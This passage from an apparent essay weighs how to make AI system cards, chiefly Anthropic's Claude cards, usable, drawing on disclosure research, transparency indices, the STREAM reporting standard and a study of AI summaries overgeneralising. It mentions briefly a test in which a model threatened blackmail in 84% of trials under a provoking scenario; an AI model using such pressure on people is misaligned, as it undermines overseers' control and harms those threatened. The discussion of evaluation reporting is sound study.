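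The number of disclosures is also a problem. Someone could perhaps study one form carefully, but the professors counted 49 separate disclosure documents at a typical mortgage closing, a figure Bubb (2015) repeats in *TMI?*, a review of their later book. The professors add that required information can take attention away from something more useful, because attention is limited. They think simplification rarely helps, since the underlying choice is still complicated.

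Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubted that a few experts can read disclosures on everyone's behalf. They thought that people who enjoy fine print are too unusual to represent ordinary customers. They also thought that consumer groups can get the information without a law requiring disclosure, and often rely on their own product tests.

Charles Howland, a lawyer at the US Environmental Protection Agency, discusses a counterexample from environmental law in The Regulatory Review's *Are Mandated Environmental, Health and Safety Risk Disclosures Really as Bad as iTunes License Agreements?*. US law requires certain industries to disclose their use of toxic chemicals. Few residents can interpret the figures, but campaign groups and other experts can do it for them. Companies were generally unwilling to publish this information before the law required it, and many had never collected it. Eric Orts argues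 in the same publication's *Defending Disclosure* that having to report something can make a company examine itself.

The argument that disclosures are useful because experts read them is stronger for Claude cards than for mortgages. Outsiders can test a released model, but unless Anthropic gives them access, they can't repeat its tests of a version without safeguards or look through records of how its staff use the model. The professors' claim that experts would get the information anyway is wrong for that kind of evidence.

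Their other doubt does apply to system cards, because the few people who read whole cards have unusual interests. Much like the borrower, a customer choosing a model has an unfamiliar decision to make and too much to read.

In The Regulatory Review's *Response to Disclosurites* (2015), the professors wrote that their case does not cover reporting to regulators, and they supported "reliable networks of ratings, reviews, and other privately disseminated scores". Much of a Claude card is material that such reviews could use. Anthropic also publishes most of each card by choice, so growing legal requirements explain little of the cards' length.

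Bubb accepted much of the criticism but rejected a general presumption against disclosure, and argued that researchers should test which disclosures work. That would be fairly easy for system cards. Researchers could give two groups different versions of the same card and ask both the same ten questions, as in the privacy experiment. There seems to be no published study of this kind.

### What the transparency scores measure

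The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index gives AI developers one point or none on each of a long list of questions. In its report on Anthropic, Stanford CRFM awarded three points for the first 18 questions, all about training data. Anthropic earned them for explaining how it acquires data, how website owners can block its crawler, and how it tells users that it may train on their data.

Anthropic lost most of the other 15 points because it declined to answer, usually saying the information was proprietary. It lost a few because its answers were too vague. For example, the Claude 4 card lists ways of cleaning training data, "including deduplication and classification", but Anthropic got no point because "including" left it unclear whether the list was complete.

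The missing answers would be short. Stanford CRFM's example answer to the question of how much data a developer used is one sentence, with figures for text, images and audio. The Claude 4 card is 123 pages long but doesn't include such a sentence. A longer card is therefore not necessarily more complete, at least on subjects the company prefers to keep private.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scores the documentation of 50 models automatically and gives Anthropic about 80%. The score covers eight sections weighted by importance, including safety evaluations (25%), critical risks such as weapons and cyberattacks (20%), and training data (15%). For each item, software searches public sources and three AI models classify the information as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, with the majority deciding. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3.

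The two results are compatible. The first 18 questions of the Stanford index cover a subject Anthropic discloses little about, while almost half of the Atlas score depends on risk and safety tests, which fill most of a Claude card.

Neither score measures ease of use. In the Stanford index, a fact earns the same point whether it is on page 3 or page 300, and facts from Anthropic's help pages also count. Mamirov and colleagues complain that AI companies scatter information across cards, blog posts and code repositories, but their software collects the pieces before scoring them, so scattering doesn't lower a company's score. Information that an AI model labels "detailed" may also still be incorrect or too hard for a person to follow.

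If companies compete on such scores, they have a reason to add material but little reason to organise it. Another score could help balance this by measuring how many minutes a newcomer needs to find ten important facts and how many they get right.

### Making a test result checkable

STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers proposed in August 2025, is a more promising way to improve the cards without lengthening them much. It covers how developers report tests of dangerous capabilities, starting with chemical and biological ones, and includes a three-page template. The name stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports".

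The standard asks for the facts someone would need to judge a result:

- what the test measures and which threat it relates to
- how the developer scored the answers
- which version of the model took the test, and with what tools and safeguards
- how human experts performed
- how the result affected the developer's conclusion

Anthropic already gives some of this information. The Mythos 5.1 card, for instance, includes the notable score for two virology tasks and the human average on a test with images. A fixed list would let readers see at once when a test had no human comparison. It could also replace some of the prose around each result, so the RSP section might not grow.

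A developer could fill in every line of the STREAM template for a badly designed test, and some details of biological tests are too dangerous to publish. STREAM also works best for tests that produce a score, whereas the most disputed decisions in recent cards, on automated AI research and on new weapons, depend heavily on expert judgement. A similar template for those decisions could still include a question about what evidence would have changed them, which is what critics most wanted to know.

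### How far to trust an AI summary

An AI model can summarise a card in minutes, but summaries often leave out important qualifications. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with the scientific texts they summarised. They tested ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and looked for conclusions broader than those in the original. For example, a summary might turn a cautious finding about the patients in one trial into a claim that a treatment works.

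Most of the models overgeneralised even when the researchers explicitly asked for accuracy. Three overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison with human-written summaries, the AI summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation.

This kind of error would be especially harmful with a system card, where results often depend on the test conditions. "The model threatened blackmail in 84% of trials" means something very different to a reader who doesn't know that Anthropic built the scenario to provoke blackmail. Human journalists dropped that context too, so the fair comparison is with the news story or forum post that someone would otherwise have read.

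The study is a weak guide to current performance. Its models are now well over a year old, and the strongest models of 2026 are much more capable. But its newer models tended to overgeneralise more than its older ones, so current models may not do better on this. The texts were also far shorter than a system card, which has many more results for a model to choose from. The study didn't measure whether the summaries left out important results.

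Asking an AI model where a system card covers a topic is safer than relying on the model's paraphrase. For example, a reader can ask for every passage on refusals of malicious coding requests, with section numbers and exact quotations, and then check them in the PDF. This check won't reveal any passages the model missed.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The evidence is strongest for listing changes between cards. In the 10-K study, the delayed price effect was weaker where investors obtained both years' reports, and comparisons in the text helped readers notice what was new. Both findings support printing the old wording beside the new. Anthropic could also list the tests it has dropped and publish a plain-text copy of each card, which would help outsiders make their own comparisons.

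Stable section numbers would mainly help people who look things up. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in the documentation they examined, including 97 for information about how to use a model. Anthropic's cards are more consistent than that, but their lower-level section numbers still change. If each recurring test had a fixed number, with "not run for this model" where necessary, regular readers could go straight to it and easily notice an omission.

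Fixed headings don't make people notice new text. The 10-K has had standard sections for decades, and investors still missed changes inside them. The headings also varied more than the rules suggest, so Cohen and colleagues had to process the filings many times to catch every version.

Mamirov and colleagues also recommend publishing documentation as data files that software can read, alongside the PDF. For a Claude card, each row could give a test's name and version, the model, the safeguards in place, the number of attempts, the score and its margin of error. Researchers could compare ten models without copying figures out of ten PDFs, and the virology test that changed between cards would show up as two versions. Anthropic must already have most of these figures in a similar form to draw its charts, so publishing them should take little extra work.

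*How much is too much, how little is too little?*, an article on the study of SEC server logs, reports that automated programs' requests for company filings rose sharply after 2008, while requests from people stayed flat. Publishing data files with the system cards would probably have the same effect, leading a small group to do more analysis without changing how many people open a card. The files also can't capture the reasoning behind a judgement such as "low risk".

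Early access for reviewers has the least direct evidence, since none of these studies tested it. If several reviewers got a nearly finished card from Anthropic a week before launch, they could publish their criticisms on release day and might catch errors such as a wrong risk level in the summary.

Anthropic would choose the reviewers, who might soften their criticism to keep their access. Reviewers could limit this risk by stating publicly how much control Anthropic had over their work, as METR did in its review of the August Risk Report. Anthropic could go further by giving up any veto except over security-sensitive details.
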